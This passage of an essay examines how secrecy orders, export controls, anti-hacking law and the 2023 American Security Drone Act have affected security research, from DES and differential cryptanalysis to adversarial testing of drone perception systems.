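The scheme seems to have faded as the field grew and more authors worked abroad. By 1989 it could do little to stop publication. That year, Xerox sent the NSA a paper by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle, on two ciphers he had designed. The NSA objected to publication, but someone who had a copy passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

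Another case from the same field shows how long secrecy can delay public research. In 1974 IBM's designers of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), for many years the main civilian cipher in the United States, knew of a powerful technique later called differential cryptanalysis. They built DES to resist it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the technique secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered and published it about 16 years later. In the meantime, designers elsewhere produced ciphers that were weak against it, including FEAL, which a Japanese telephone company introduced in 1987. The secrecy protected American intelligence and left users of those ciphers exposed, as both sides in the present dispute would have predicted.

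### Orders that researchers can't ignore

Binding restrictions have had clearer effects. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2019), the economist Daniel Gross studied more than 11,000 American patent applications that the government ordered kept secret during the Second World War. Companies that received these orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Secrecy also reduced later inventions that built on the hidden ones, but it appears to have kept the technology out of public view, as intended. These were wartime orders on inventions with commercial value, so the size of the effect may not carry over to an academic who studies printed patterns.

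The argument that export controls harm unclassified science is better developed than the evidence for it. In *The Critical Technologies Approach*, Fogleman and Viator (1990) examined the Pentagon's list of technologies it considered militarily critical. The classified version had more than 700 pages and the public one 243, so scientists could not find out in advance whether an idea was on the list. Fogleman and Viator argued that this uncertainty makes scientists cautious, because nobody wants to risk prison for a paper, and that the controls had already stifled creativity.

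The mechanism is believable and fits DARPA's SABER programme, whose classification guide outside researchers can't read. But Fogleman and Viator described an incentive and did not count abandoned projects. They also accepted that the controls were lawful, that agencies now applied them more narrowly and that public clashes over papers seemed to have ended.

### Legal fear among AI security researchers

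The best figures on researchers' fear of legal action come from ordinary software security. In a survey published in 2016 by a group that the US Commerce Department had convened, 60 per cent of security researchers named the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a manufacturer to disclose a flaw. Yet 92 per cent said they generally used some form of coordinated disclosure, so many evidently worry about legal action and report flaws anyway. The survey could not count people who avoided the work altogether, since they would not have answered it.

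The evidence on how restrictions affect research into attacks on AI is mostly argument. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues, in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), noted that American courts disagreed about the scope of the main anti-hacking law, so researchers could not be sure which attacks were legal. The Supreme Court narrowed that law in 2021. Kumar then helped to organise the 2022 workshop that Musser and colleagues described, where most participants saw no need to amend anti-hacking laws for attacks on AI and preferred agencies to clarify how existing rules apply. The participants included lawyers, company staff and academics, but were unlikely to include people whom the law had scared away from the field.

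In 2024 more than 350 people signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their models in good faith. The letter shows that the concern is widespread, but not how much research the companies' rules have prevented. Most of the signatories were concerned with chatbots and image generators, and a company can cut off a researcher's access to those by closing an account. A researcher who buys a drone and holds a sheet in front of it depends less on the maker's permission.

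The open literature on attacks against perception is still growing, so researchers show no sign of leaving the subject as a whole. They could still be avoiding its military side, but nobody seems to have checked. Nobody knows how many findings SABER loses by excluding foreign students on ordinary visas.

### Drones that federal money can't fly

A more recent American law, the American Security Drone Act, passed in December 2023, restricts drones rather than papers. It stopped federal agencies from buying drones from certain foreign companies, mainly Chinese ones. From 22 December 2025, it also barred the use of federal money, including research grants, to buy or operate these drones.

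The Act exempts the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice and State when the national interest requires them to use such drones for purposes that include research and testing in electronic warfare, cybersecurity and counter-drone technology. Narrower exemptions include some aviation safety work and accident investigations. Other agencies can seek waivers case by case. A university team with a civilian science grant has no exemption of its own, but it can fly the same drone with private money.

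The Act probably explains why Xie and colleagues note in their FlyTrap umbrella study that all their experiments ended before that date. All three products they tested came from Chinese companies, two from DJI and one from the maker of the HoverAir. There is no obvious scientific reason to mention the date, and the note seems meant to show that the team had complied with the law.

The ban may not have stopped any of the researchers' work, since they presented the paper at a conference in February 2026 and would have had to finish the experiments by about then anyway. It is more likely to hinder anyone who wants to repeat them. More flights would make the success rates more precise, and somebody should repeat the test whenever DJI changes its software. An American laboratory that depends on civilian grants now needs a waiver or other money to do either, while a laboratory in Europe can buy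 the drone in a shop.

The lab could test an American drone instead. That might be more useful to the US armed forces, which have largely stopped flying DJI's products. It would be less useful to the many American police forces and farmers who still own DJI drones, or to Ukraine, where soldiers on both sides have flown them in large numbers.

The exemptions may also change who does this research and on what terms. A team that can't test a Chinese drone on a civilian grant may be able to do so under a Pentagon contract, but that contract may require the team to get official approval before publishing or even warning the manufacturer. There are no published counts of the tests that teams have moved to Pentagon contracts or dropped.
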